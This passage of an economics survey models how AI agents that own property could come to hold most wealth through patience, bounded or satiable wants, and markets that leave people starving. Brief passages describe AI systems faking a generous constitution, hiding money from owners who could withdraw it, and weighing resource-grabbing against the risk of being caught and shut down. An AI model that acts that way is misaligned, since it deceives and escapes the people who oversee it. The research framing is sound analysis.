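Under the strict rule, people received hardly more beer than under simple punishment, because so many farms refused to trade. The flexible rule did best but did not stop the decline. Under the other three constitutions, farms sent people only about 6 percent of their beer in the final 20 rounds.

Competition explains only part of that decline. In each round, a farm had a 25 percent chance of losing one of its ten possible principles at random. At that rate, about 92 percent of family lines would have lost their original sharing principle within 100 rounds, even if selfish farms had no advantage. Chassang chose high rates of change so that the simulations would need less computation. The differences between constitutions are more informative, since all four faced the same random changes.

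The approach requires agents to read each other's real constitutions. An agent that displayed a generous constitution but followed a selfish one would reintroduce the hidden differences that defeat buyers in Ely and Szentes's model. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge each other by their past choices.

People could also apply the pressure themselves, as long as AI systems still need them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, note that copies of an AI share the same software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once. Helping people slows an AI lineage's growth somewhat in normal years, but it improves the lineage's chances of surviving a disaster if people favor the copies that have helped them when deciding which to restore.

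People's judgement only has to be accurate enough for this to work. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine that takes slightly too much almost always escapes any penalty. In Lo and Zhao's, even small lapses bring a penalty, because a lineage in which slightly fewer copies help people also has slightly fewer copies restored.

The insurance loses its value once AI systems become good enough at repairing themselves. Even without better repair technology, each system gets less of the limited human help as the AI population grows. If AI systems can keep growing without that help, selection can eventually stop favouring helpfulness. Even if selection still favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for people to survive. Checking which AI systems deserve help also takes effort, while everyone shares in the benefits of helpful AI. Lo and Zhao find that if those benefits are shared equally, natural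 selection favours people who leave the checking to others.

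## Whether AI agents save more than people

In Chassang's simulated beer economy, the farms that invested most tended to take over from the rest. An AI that legally owned property could gain on people in the same way, without diverting anything, by spending a smaller fraction of its wealth each year. Korinek's 2018 slides list greater patience among the ways AI systems could accumulate resources, but give no reason to expect it. This assumption matters a lot because even a small difference in patience eventually determines who owns nearly everything.

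### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Economists first studied this problem for human families. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps saving until it has all it could want, a state Ramsey called bliss. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate runs down its capital and then borrows, until its income after interest is just enough to live on. If m of the n families are thrifty, the economy settles where

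total income = m·x1 + (n − m)·x2

A family needs an income of x1 to reach bliss and x2 to survive. Ramsey only sketched the argument, so economists call it the Ramsey conjecture.

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version in which households cannot borrow against their future wages and always want to consume more. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the rest live on their wages.

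The saving rule from the start of the report shows why. A household's consumption grows by a factor of βR a year, where β is its discount factor and R is the gross return. In a steady state consumption is constant, so any household that owns capital must have βR = 1. All households face the same R, so this can be true for only one value of β. It must be the highest one, or the most patient household would have βR above 1 and would still be getting richer. Everyone else has βR below 1 and prefers to consume sooner. They sell their capital, and once it is gone they can spend only what they earn.

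Suppose AI systems have a discount factor of 0.99 and people have one of 0.96. As the AI systems accumulate capital, the return on capital falls to about 1 percent a year. People would need a return of about 4.2 percent to keep their wealth constant, so they spend it down.

If wages also vanish, people have only their wealth to live on. Because they consume 4 percent of whatever remains, their wealth never runs out completely, but it shrinks by 3 percent a year. It halves about every 23 years, and less than 5 percent is left after a century.

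### When returns do not fall

In an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, the return stays the same however much the AI systems save. With logarithmic utility and no wages, each side's wealth grows by its own βR each year. R is the same for both and cancels out, so the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth grows each year by the factor

β(AI) / β(human)

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, this factor is 1.03125. If AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it reaches 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.03125 years, or about 149. With a gross return of 1.10, human wealth grows by 5.6 percent a year in the meantime:

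| Year | AI share of wealth | Human consumption share | Human wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 44% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 42% | 15 |
| 100 | 18% | 36% | 230 |
| 149 | 50% | 22% | 3,400 |
| 200 | 83% | 8% | 54,000 |
| 300 | 99% | 0.4% | 13 million |

Human consumption starts at only 44 percent of output after depreciation because people reinvest most of their income. In year 149, when people and AI systems are equally rich, people still consume four times as much because they spend 4 percent of their wealth and AI systems spend 1 percent. AI consumption overtakes human consumption only after about 194 years.

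In this economy, people's share of wealth tends to zero while the amount they consume grows without limit. Everyone earns the same return, unlike in the two separate economies that Growiec and colleagues describe, and the difference in patience is enough to cause this outcome.

The 3,400-fold gain in human wealth is much less certain than the fall in the human share, because it requires a 10 percent return for a century and a half. If the return were 3 percent, AI systems would still own half of all wealth after 149 years, but human wealth would have fallen by more than 80 percent. People get richer only if the return stays above 4.2 percent.

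### Returns, wages and land

The 149 years are also sensitive to the other assumptions. In each row below, AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital.

| Assumption | Years until AI systems own half |
|---|---|
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, equal returns | 149 |
| Discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, equal returns | 443 |
| Equal patience, AI systems earn 13% and people 10% | 171 |
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, AI systems earn 13% and people 10% | 80 |
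| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, equal returns, future wages worth twice people's capital | 185 |
| Equal patience, equal returns | never |

An advantage of three percentage points in returns matters nearly as much as the original gap in patience. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems might earn more because they understand new industries sooner. Trammell and Patel expect AI to invest for everyone, so that two owners who spend the same on advice get equally good advice. A person who can hire a good AI adviser has no obvious reason to earn lower returns than an equally wealthy AI.

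Attitudes to risk also affect how fast wealth grows. Suppose an investment doubles or halves each year with equal probability. An owner who keeps half of their wealth in it multiplies that wealth by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.75 in a bad one, for average growth of about 6 percent a year. An owner who puts everything in typically sees no growth, since one doubling and one halving cancel out. Investing half follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, the people who invest roughly by this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

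Better forecasts are a less reliable advantage. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) finds that, for a wide range of plausible preferences, investors with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside better-informed ones or even dominate them. The better forecaster may invest more wisely but also consume more.

Falling computer prices could make an AI that consumes only computing save a smaller fraction of its wealth. They raise its real return, and a higher return lowers its saving rate if it is less willing to put off consumption than logarithmic utility implies. With θ at 0.5 in Angeletos's formula and a discount factor of 0.96, an AI with a real return of 31 percent would invest about 86 percent of its wealth each year, while a person with a real return of 2 percent would invest 97 percent. The AI's share of the world's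 assets could then shrink even as it bought more computing every year.

Wages delay the AI takeover of capital but don't prevent it. If people are certain to receive wages forever, and those wages are worth twice their capital, AI agents come to own half of all capital 36 years later than they would if people had no wages.

New arrivals can change the outcome more. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) study an economy where new households keep arriving without wealth. They find that if labour and capital are substitutes, the less patient may keep some capital permanently, because newcomers dilute the holdings of the patient and the return on capital doesn't have to fall until only the most patient still save. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the outcome Ramsey described to this one.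 But newcomers without wealth need wages to begin saving, so the result is little reassurance if AI has made human labour worthless.

When land is scarce, returns fall again, as in Becker's model. Suppose the economy has stopped growing and patient AI agents have pushed the return down to about 1 percent. Land that yields a rent of 1 a year then sells for 99. After collecting the rent, its human owner has 100 and wants to consume 4 percent of it, so they spend the rent and sell land worth 3, which leaves them with 3 percent less land the next year. In Korinek's framework, people disappear only if they lose their land, sell it or never had any, and here they sell it willingly at a fair price.

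If technical progress raises output and rents by more than about 3.1 percent a year, it outweighs this loss and human wealth still grows in absolute terms. Below that rate, human wealth shrinks every year even as the economy grows.

### When patience changes with wealth

All these calculations keep the discount factors fixed. Many economists find the Ramsey conjecture unrealistic for this reason and have looked for preferences under which patient and impatient households can both keep some wealth.

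The best-known attempt to keep the most patient agent from ending up with all the capital uses recursive preferences, under which the weight an agent puts on the future can depend on how much it consumes. Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, assume that agents become less patient as they get richer. The most patient agent then gains wealth until its discount factor falls to the level of the others, and every agent keeps some capital.

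This solution works in an economy that doesn't grow, but Farmer and Lahiri (2003), in *Recursive Preferences and Balanced Growth*, show that it fails in one that grows steadily. If higher consumption made people less patient, growth would make everyone less patient every year, and they would not keep saving enough to sustain the growth. Steady growth therefore requires that an agent's patience not depend on its level of consumption. Farmer and Lahiri prove that two such agents can share a steadily growing economy only if their discount factors are equal, which brings back the original problem.

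They get a stable division of wealth by assuming that agents care about their relative position. An agent becomes less patient as it grows richer compared with the rest of the world, and more patient as it falls behind. Suppose AI systems always invest 99 percent of their wealth each year, while people invest 96 percent when they own everything, rising steadily to 99.5 percent as their share falls to zero. People's share would fall to a seventh, at which point they would also invest 99 percent, and their share would stay there.

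Farmer and Lahiri also apply their assumption to an economy like the AK one, where a poor country saves more and catches up while a rich one slows down. They take the rest of the world's growth rate as given, so the example describes one small country rather than two large groups of owners that affect each other. It also assumes that savers care how their wealth compares with others'. An AI built for some other purpose may not care whether it is richer than people, and people may not save more when they notice they are falling behind.

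Patience could also rise with wealth. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, models households that can pay to become more patient, for example through education. Their patience declines unless they keep investing in it. Households that start with enough wealth and patience invest in more of both. Those that start with too little stop investing in patience, save less and eventually lose everything. Hayashi finds this split when the return on capital is constant or falls only slightly as capital accumulates.

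The split could benefit people in an AK economy. If human owners became as patient as AI systems after 50 years, when they were already 15 times as rich as at the start, the AI share of wealth would stay at about 4 percent permanently. But Hayashi's model has a boundary, and because humanity is made up of many households, some people would probably cross it while others lost what they had.

The average person's patience matters little in the long run. Suppose AI systems with a discount factor of 0.99 own 1 percent of all wealth, equally patient human trusts own another 1 percent, and people with a discount factor of 0.96 own the rest. The AI systems and the trusts eventually own half of all wealth each, so the human share tends to 50 percent, although most people belong to the group whose share disappears. Unequal saving among people can keep wealth in human hands while concentrating it among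 very few people.

People might also save more in advance, as households do in Maresca's model because wealth will decide who controls AI labour. This would mainly cause a delay, since halving the AI systems' initial share from 1 percent to 0.5 percent postpones the halfway point by 23 years.

Patient people might avoid buying from AI. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) adds discounting to an economy like Cai and colleagues', in which the AI buys only from itself. If the economy's two people care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which they buy only from each other, even when the AI would give a buyer a better service today. This is because money spent on the other person returns after two periods, while money spent on the AI never does. With a discount factor of 0.96 per period, a person should buy from the AI only if its service is worth at least 13 times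 as much as the human one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI's service has to be worth only a third more.

### Whether an AI would be patient

An AI doesn't have to die. Ramsey showed that a person with a limited lifespan saves less than one who lives for ever, and the effect can be large. With logarithmic utility, an agent that has T years left and no interest in what happens afterwards consumes the fraction

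(1 − β) / (1 − β^T)

of its wealth this year. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lives for ever consumes 1 percent. One with 40 years left consumes 3 percent, so mortality alone accounts for two thirds of the difference between the AI and the people in the main example. People do leave money to their heirs, but Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of it is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned.

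An AI might also lack the human tendency to care less about later enjoyment, which Ramsey attributed to a "weakness of the imagination". In his illustration, a family that earns £500 a year and doesn't discount future enjoyment at all should save about £300, far more than anyone would normally recommend. An AI that didn't discount could also save very heavily, at least until it had all it wanted.

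Korinek, drawing on Omohundro and Bostrom, argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources. This leads to long-run saving only if the AI has goals that it can serve better by waiting. An AI that has to finish a project by Friday also has a reason to gather resources, but it will spend them all by Friday.

Designers can choose those goals, and a short horizon makes even a patient AI spend quickly. By the same formula, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a ten-year mandate would spend about 10 percent of its wealth in the first year and everything by the end of the tenth. If AI systems can commit to a policy more easily than people, a designer could commit one to spending on schedule as easily as to saving. A person could also put an AI in charge of a family trust, which would make the family as patient as the AI.

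An AI is also less patient if its owners can withdraw its funds. If there is a chance p each year that the AI loses everything, and it cares only about what it can buy itself, its discount factor β becomes β·(1 − p). A risk of just over 3 percent a year would lower a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.96 and remove the AI's advantage over people. A smaller risk would remove the advantage of AI systems as a group, because withdrawals also reduce their wealth directly. If owners withdrew all the funds of 1.5 percent of AI systems each year, the group's wealth would no longer grow faster than people's.

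An AI might respond by hiding its money or by leaving it to a successor with the same goals. With such a successor, replacing the AI would not shorten its planning horizon. If the AI's owner can take back everything at any time, the AI is more like a fund manager, and its savings still belong to a person.

The arguments about lifespan and horizons imply that designers would, at first, have most of the control over how much AI systems save. Competition among AI systems that own wealth would gradually reduce that control, because the most patient systems would come to hold most AI wealth, however patient the typical one was. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, and designers give nearly all of them short horizons. If a few systems holding one thousandth of that 1 percent had a discount factor of 0.99, and every other owner had one of 0.96, those few would own half of all wealth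 after about 374 years.

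## Whether AI wants have a limit

A patient owner keeps getting richer relative to everyone else only if it keeps wanting more. In Ramsey's model, thrifty families stop saving when they reach "bliss", the point at which more income would add nothing to their lives. If an AI's wants had a similar limit, it might leave plenty for people even if it earned most of the economy's income.

### How an AI would spend as it grew richer

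An agent has satiable preferences if, beyond some point, having more of everything doesn't increase its utility. Its preferences are diminishing if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as with logarithmic utility, and linear if every dollar adds the same amount.

Diminishing preferences can also be bounded, which means that utility keeps rising but never passes a ceiling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to have roughly this utility function:

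u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, and α (alpha) sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The table applies the same formula to an AI's yearly spending c in dollars, with α = 0.01. The AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and earns a safe return of 10 percent.

| Preferences | Utility of spending c | How spending changes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | c | the AI postpones all of it |
| Logarithmic | ln c | grows by 8.9 percent a year |
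| Bounded | 1 − e^(−0.01c) | grows by about $8.50 a year |
| Satiable | c up to $100, then constant | never needs to exceed $100 a year |

For the bounded row, the reasoning behind the logarithmic saving rule gives

c(t+1) = c(t) + ln(βR)/α

Spending therefore grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Wealth does too, rising by about $94 a year however rich the AI already is. People with a discount factor of 0.96 would increase their wealth by 5.6 percent a year at the same return, so this AI's share of all wealth would fall towards zero even though it is more patient than they are. An AI with logarithmic utility that started with 1 percent of all wealth would own half after 149 years. One with linear utility would take about 113 years, because it would reinvest everything as long as βR stayed above one.

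A bounded AI falls behind because, once it is rich, it spends nearly all the return on its wealth. It therefore does not necessarily leave more for people in the meantime. Whether it falls behind also depends on growth. In Becker's economy, which settles into a steady state, a bounded AI that was more patient than everyone else would still end up with all the capital, because it never stops wanting a little more.

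Preferences also affect how much risk an owner takes. A linear AI would put everything into an investment that doubles or halves each year with equal probability, because the average gain is 25 percent. Most such AIs would not grow richer, but a lucky few would become enormously rich. Forethought expects a bounded AI to avoid risky assets so strongly that it could hardly build a fortune by investing.

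### Why satiation troubles the theory of markets

The first welfare theorem needs agents who always want more, and its proof shows why. Suppose some rearrangement of goods would help one agent and hurt nobody. The agent who gains could not have afforded its new goods, or it would have bought them already. Every other agent's new goods must cost at least its whole budget, because an agent who always wants more would otherwise have spent the leftover money on something better. Together, the new goods would cost more than everything in the economy is worth, which is impossible.

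The second step fails if an agent is satiated, because the agent may be just as content with goods that cost half its budget. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) uses the same kind of proof to extend the theorem to economies with autonomous AI systems, so the extension has the same weakness.

There may also be no equilibrium. Suppose an economy has 100 units of a single good. AI systems own 80 but want only 30, while people own 20 and always want more. At any positive price, the AI systems take 30 and people can afford 20, so 50 units are left over. At a price of zero, people would want unlimited amounts, so no price clears the market.

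Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, solve this problem by sharing out the unspent money as dividends. Each agent's budget constraint becomes

p·x ≤ p·e + d

where p is the price, x what the agent consumes, e its endowment and d its dividend. In the example, a dividend of 50 lets people buy all the leftover units.

The idea began with markets in which prices cannot change. *Optimality properties of rationing schemes* (Müller and Drèze, 1980) studies rationing in which buyers need coupons as well as money, and the coupons have their own prices. These buyers may have money they can't use, much like satiated agents. *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (Mas-Colell, 1992) considers cases where an agent can consume only up to a natural limit. An AI confined to one data centre might be an example, since it can use only so much electricity.

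Dividends restore equilibrium but don't determine who gets the surplus. If two people own the 20 units, the 50 could all go to one of them or be split equally, and either outcome would be Pareto efficient. Dreze and Aumann narrow the possibilities with the Shapley value, which rewards agents for their average contribution to the groups they could join. In a market with many small agents, the dividends then depend only on the trades each agent can make. An agent with more possible trades gets a larger dividend whether or not it wants one, so an AI with many ways to trade could receive more than a person and leave it unspent.

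Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, object that a market would not pay these dividends by itself, so a social planner would have to. They show that an ordinary equilibrium exists without dividends if a satiated agent would be equally content with more than the economy could give it.

This result is bad for people in the example. If AI systems are as content with 80 or 200 units as with 30, keeping all 80 is an equilibrium. People then consume 20, and the 50 units that AI systems keep beyond the first 30 benefit nobody.

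Another version replaces dividends with paper money that has no use of its own. *Indivisible goods and fiat money* credits Kajii (1996) with showing that the two approaches are equivalent. People could buy the 50 surplus units with paper that the AI systems never spend. An AI that didn't mind holding the surplus would be indifferent between keeping it and trading it for the paper.

### What happens to the surplus

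Suppose instead that AI systems earn the 80 each year from their services and capital, and that they still want only 30. Three things can happen to the remaining 50.

| What happens to the 50 | Output this year | People's income this year |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems reinvest it | 100 | 20 |
| AI systems pass it on to people | 100 | 70 |
| AI systems never produce it | 50 | about 20 |

If the AI systems reinvest, people's income stays at 20 this year and the AI systems' income rises next year, to 85 if the return is 10 percent. People gain later only if the new capital raises their wages or the rent on their land. A satiated AI might reinvest as a precaution, or because it had no other instructions.

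Passing the surplus on is the only outcome that raises people's income directly. It could happen through gifts, taxes or a rule that sends unspent earnings to the AI's owner. An AI that had enough would not mind, but someone would still have to set up the transfer.

If the AI systems earn their income by working, they could instead work less. They could cover their wants with three eighths of their present effort, and people would then have no more than before. People whose jobs depend on AI services could even have less, though workers who compete with AI might see their wages rise.

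Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that satisfied AI systems might try less hard. It suggests that developers offer a small bonus for good work, which might prevent this, but only if the AI still wants something the bonus can provide. Forethought argues that an AI with diminishing preferences need not work less hard as it gets richer. People often do because effort is unpleasant, but an AI that did not mind effort would work for any extra dollar, however little it valued the dollar. This argument applies to bounded preferences but not satiable ones, since a satiated AI gains nothing from more pay.

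Limits on what AI systems want can help people even if no surplus reaches them, by reducing competition for scarce inputs. Suppose there are 100 plots of land for rent. People have 50 to spend on land and AI systems have 150, so each plot rents for 2 and people get 25 plots. If the AI systems want only 40 plots, the rent falls to about 0.83 and people get the other 60. Renters are much better off, but landowners lose because total rent falls from 200 to about 83.

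### Copies with limited wants

A limit on what each AI wants does not limit what all AI systems want together. In Korinek's 2018 framework, total absorption is the amount each entity absorbs multiplied by the number of entities. The essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that there is no conceptual barrier to extremely large populations.

Suppose AI systems with capped wants use 60 of an economy's 100 units of output, and that their number grows by 10 percent a year while output grows by 5 percent.

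| Year | Output | What AI systems want | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 128 | 97 | 31 |
| 10 | 163 | 156 | 7 |
| 11 | 171 | 171 | 0 |

After about 11 years, the AI systems together want everything the economy produces, although each wants no more than it did at the start. If each wanted half as much, this would take about 26 years. Slower copying would delay this more. If the number of AI systems grew by 6 percent a year, it would take about 54 years, and if their number grew no faster than output, people would keep their 40 percent share.

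AI systems would need income to pay for what they want. As Hanson argued, competition among copies pushes wages down to the cost of running a copy, so copies that lived on wages alone would stop multiplying once an additional copy could no longer earn that much. Copies that owned land or capital could keep multiplying for longer.

The illustration also gives each copy its own limit, but all the copies might share one. Forethought raises this question about paying AI systems to cooperate, which it calculates might cost as little as 10 cents a day. That would be enough for all the copies if each cares about the others' resources as much as its own, but a million copies that care only about themselves would cost $100,000 a day. In the illustration, a shared limit would keep AI wants at 60 however many copies there were, and people would have 111 of the 171 by year 11.

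### Limited goals and unlimited resources

By Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, even an AI with a limited goal has reason to gather more resources than the goal seems to need. Suppose an AI wants only to finish one task, and spending x dollars on it succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−0.01x)

With $100, the AI fails about 37 percent of the time. With $1,000, it fails about once in 22,000 attempts, and with $2,000, about once in 485 million. More money always reduces the risk further, so the AI is never quite satisfied.

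An AI that maximises its chance of completing a task has a bounded utility function, with the chance of success as its utility. Like an AI with unlimited wants, it would take another billion dollars if doing so required no effort and carried no risk. But it would turn the money down if taking it posed even a small risk to the task. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on the effort and risk involved in acquiring resources, including the chance that people catch it and shut it down.

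Much of the disagreement about whether AI agents gather resources concerns how strong the tendency is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the claim that agents seek power. A randomly chosen agent offered more power might be at least as likely to take it as to refuse, more likely to take it, or almost certain to take it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on Bostrom's argument, acknowledges the philosopher Gallow's view that random desires produce only a bias towards such choices.

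More resources may also not improve the best result an agent can achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows only that this result does not get worse if the agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones at no extra cost. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes wanting some power from wanting a catastrophic amount. Most people, for example, pursue money at times without trying to own everything.

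These are good objections to the claim that every AI will want everything, but it may take only a few unlimited wants to produce much the same outcome. Suppose an AI's utility is

min(a, 10) + 0.01·b

where a is its spending on a limited want and b its spending on an unlimited one. The AI cares a hundred times as much about the first want, dollar for dollar. With an income of 10, it spends everything on that want. With an income of 1,000, it spends 99 percent on the other. Redwood Research describes a similar danger with an AI that is 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy part, only the ambition is left to direct what the AI does, although the AI still has its easy satisfactions to lose if developers catch it misbehaving.

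If only a small minority of AI systems have unlimited wants, they will keep accumulating wealth after the others stop, and could eventually own most AI wealth.

### Building in a limit

Developers may be able to choose how much an AI wants. Forethought accepts that it might be very hard to stop AI systems wanting resources, and proposes instead making extra resources quickly lose their value to them. If α, which sets how quickly that value falls, were 0.01 per dollar, an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of about $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. An AI that discounted future pay at 10 percent a year would value a wage of about 10 cents a day at $394. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the equivalent wage would be about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable AI.

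Forethought also explains why training an AI to have a limit might change its final goals. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, values each one equally, and can always turn a dollar into one more paperclip. It should then value every dollar equally. Training it to value extra dollars less must therefore change what it wants, make it mistaken about what dollars can buy, or make it irrational. Mistakes or irrationality would harm its performance in the rest of training, so a change in what it wants seems most likely. This is a conjecture, and the limit might not hold when the stakes are far larger than in training.

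Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an AI for which money, computing power and other assets quickly lose their value. They trained four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as though such a description were always in their instructions. The models then chose between likely, modest payments and unlikely, large ones.

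The researchers also changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or requiring the model to act through a software tool. The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models still chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing gambles it should have accepted.

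All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as a side effect, but an AI that cared less about the future would save less. In the standard test questions, the models had to imagine having a bank account, so their answers do not show how an AI would treat wealth it really owned.

### What the models assume

The models in which AI systems take most of the output generally assume that these systems have either unlimited wants or none.

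| Model | What the AI wants |
|---|---|
| Korinek and Lockwood | logarithmic utility from spending on its own goals |
| Pinter | profit, plus a logarithmic score for diverted capacity |
| Cai and colleagues | a fixed utility from each dollar it spends on itself |
| *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* | a fixed reward for each unit of wealth it spends on itself |
| Ely and Szentes | nothing; its program decides how many copies it makes |
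| Growiec and colleagues | unspecified |

Korinek uses growth functions for machines and people instead of modeling their wants explicitly. In these functions, machines with income to spare multiply without limit, while people in poor countries use spare income to live better but do not multiply any faster.

None of these models includes AI agents that own property and have limited wants, so none shows what would happen to the surplus. The "jungle", a model of an economy in which the strong take what they want from the weak, does limit how much each agent can consume.

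## Efficient outcomes that leave people almost nothing

If AI systems always want more, the first welfare theorem applies to an economy they share with people, so competitive markets lead to a Pareto efficient outcome. People may still get very little. Even an economy in which AI systems own everything is Pareto efficient, because giving people any land or food would mean taking it from an AI that wanted it.

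### How people could die in an efficient market

Suppose an economy has 100 plots of land and one other good, compute. People own 4 plots and earn 3 units of compute a year, while AI systems own the other 96 plots and earn E units. People want only land, so they keep their own plots and spend all their compute on renting more. AI systems spend half their budget on land and keep the rest as compute. If a plot rents for p units of compute,

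people's plots = (3 + 4p)/p

AI systems' plots = ½·(E + 96p)/p

The two add up to 100 when p = (3 + E/2)/48.

| AI earnings | Rent for a plot | People's plots | AI systems' plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.24 | 16.5 | 83.5 |
| 42 | 0.50 | 10 | 90 |
| 47 | 0.55 | 9.4 | 90.6 |
| 470 | 4.96 | 4.6 | 95.4 |

If people need 10 plots to survive, they die once AI systems earn more than 42 units of compute. Nobody has taken anything from them, since they still own 4 plots and earn 3 units of compute. Between the first row and the third, their income measured in compute rises by about a third because their land is worth more, but it buys 43 percent less land.

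Every row is efficient. AI systems have all the compute, which people don't want, so people can gain only if AI systems give up land, which would leave the AI systems worse off.

### Coles and Hammond's farmers

Economic theory usually assumes away efficient outcomes that leave people almost nothing. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, note that standard general equilibrium theory assumes everyone could survive without trading. Since trade is voluntary, it could not then cause anyone to starve. The assumption is false for most people, who could not survive for long on what they own and can make by themselves.

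Coles and Hammond drop the assumption in a model of farmers who differ only in how much land they own. Suppose a unit of food takes one plot and one unit of labour to grow. Each person needs 1 unit of food and can supply 2 units of labour, and there are 1.5 plots per person. The land can then grow 50% more food than everyone needs, but farming all of it takes only 1.5 of the 2 units of labour each person can supply. If everyone survived, the surplus labour would push the wage down to zero, and people without land would starve.

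If 40 percent of people own no land, the market clears only after 25 percent of the population has starved. Labour is then just scarce enough for a full year's work to pay for 1 unit of food. The surviving landless people, 15 percent of the original population, live on that wage, while landowners have 2.25 units of food each on average. Coles and Hammond prove that this equilibrium is efficient, because more people could survive only if some of the survivors ate less.

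The wage can also stay at zero. If at least 75 percent of people in the example owned a plot or more, these owners could do all the farm work themselves, and everyone with less than one plot would starve. AI workers could put people in the same position, because deaths would not make labour scarce again if builders kept adding machines.

The efficiency result depends on Coles and Hammond's odd assumption that people who are going to starve still prefer more food to less. Otherwise, their food could benefit somebody else without making them worse off, so the outcome would be inefficient. In the land example, if people who would die anyway got no benefit from their 9.4 plots, efficiency would require giving those plots to the AI systems. The plots could also keep about 94 percent of people alive if the rest gave up their shares, but that would not be a Pareto improvement because the rest would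 be worse off.

### Starvation without theft

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people starve when they cannot legally obtain enough food, which can happen even when food is plentiful. He uses the term "exchange entitlement" for what people can obtain by using or trading what they own. This can shrink even if their property stays the same, for example if other people become richer and bid up the price of food.

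Sen's main case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimates killed about three million people. The rice supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Yet the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 14 rupees per maund (82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943. Military spending had raised demand in the cities, and farm labourers' wages did not keep up with prices. Some people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected, which Sen gives as an example of the law upholding property rights against the hungry.

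In the land example, AI systems correspond to Calcutta. The comparison is limited because the state also helped decide who ate. Public and employers' schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees in Calcutta, and the government bought rice in the countryside to feed the city. Sen also notes that critics had long questioned the official crop figures. Bengal is therefore good evidence that people can starve because others have more purchasing power, but weaker evidence about what an unregulated market would have done.

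Sen also reports that food has often left regions where people were starving, as it did during the Irish famine of the 1840s. We should expect this in a market where hungry people have no money, because they cannot outbid buyers elsewhere. Producing more food would not necessarily help them. In the land example, people become worse off between the first row and the third, even though the economy's total compute rises from 20 to 50 units.

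### Reaching a different efficient outcome

Under certain conditions, any Pareto efficient allocation can be the equilibrium of a competitive market if someone first redistributes endowments in the right way. This result, the second welfare theorem, implies that society need not give up efficiency to get a fairer outcome.

The main condition is convexity, which roughly means that agents like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that producers have no economies of scale. Survival violates this condition because a person needs a minimum amount of food to live, and half that amount does not provide half the benefit. Coles and Hammond show that the theorem can still hold when the population is so large that each individual makes a negligible difference.

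In the land example, a small transfer is enough to rescue people. When AI systems earn 47 units, people can reach 10 plots if the AI systems give them 0.6 of a plot, or a third of a unit of compute each year. If AI earnings grew to 470 units, the yearly transfer would have to rise to 28.5 units, about 6 percent of those earnings. A single transfer of six plots would be enough however rich the AI systems became, because people would then own all the land they needed.

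None of these transfers is a Pareto improvement, because the AI systems lose something. Both outcomes are efficient, so anyone who prefers the second needs a standard other than efficiency, such as a belief that survival matters more than a little extra land.

The form of redistribution matters too. In Coles and Hammond's model, everyone survives if land is divided equally or if a tax on land rent funds a payment to each person that is enough to live on. In the numerical example, this tax would take two thirds of all rent, and landowners' average consumption would fall from 2.25 units of food to about 1.83. Subsidising food prevents no deaths, because the price that farmers receive rises by the full amount of the subsidy. This result depends on food production always using land and labour in the same proportions.

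A subsidy on renting or using land would leave people worse off in the AI example. Suppose a 10 percent tax on everyone's compute earnings pays for an equal subsidy on each plot. Since the amount of land is fixed, the subsidy benefits landowners. People own 4 percent of the land but earn 6 percent of the compute, so they pay in more than they get back and end up with about 9.3 plots instead of 9.4.

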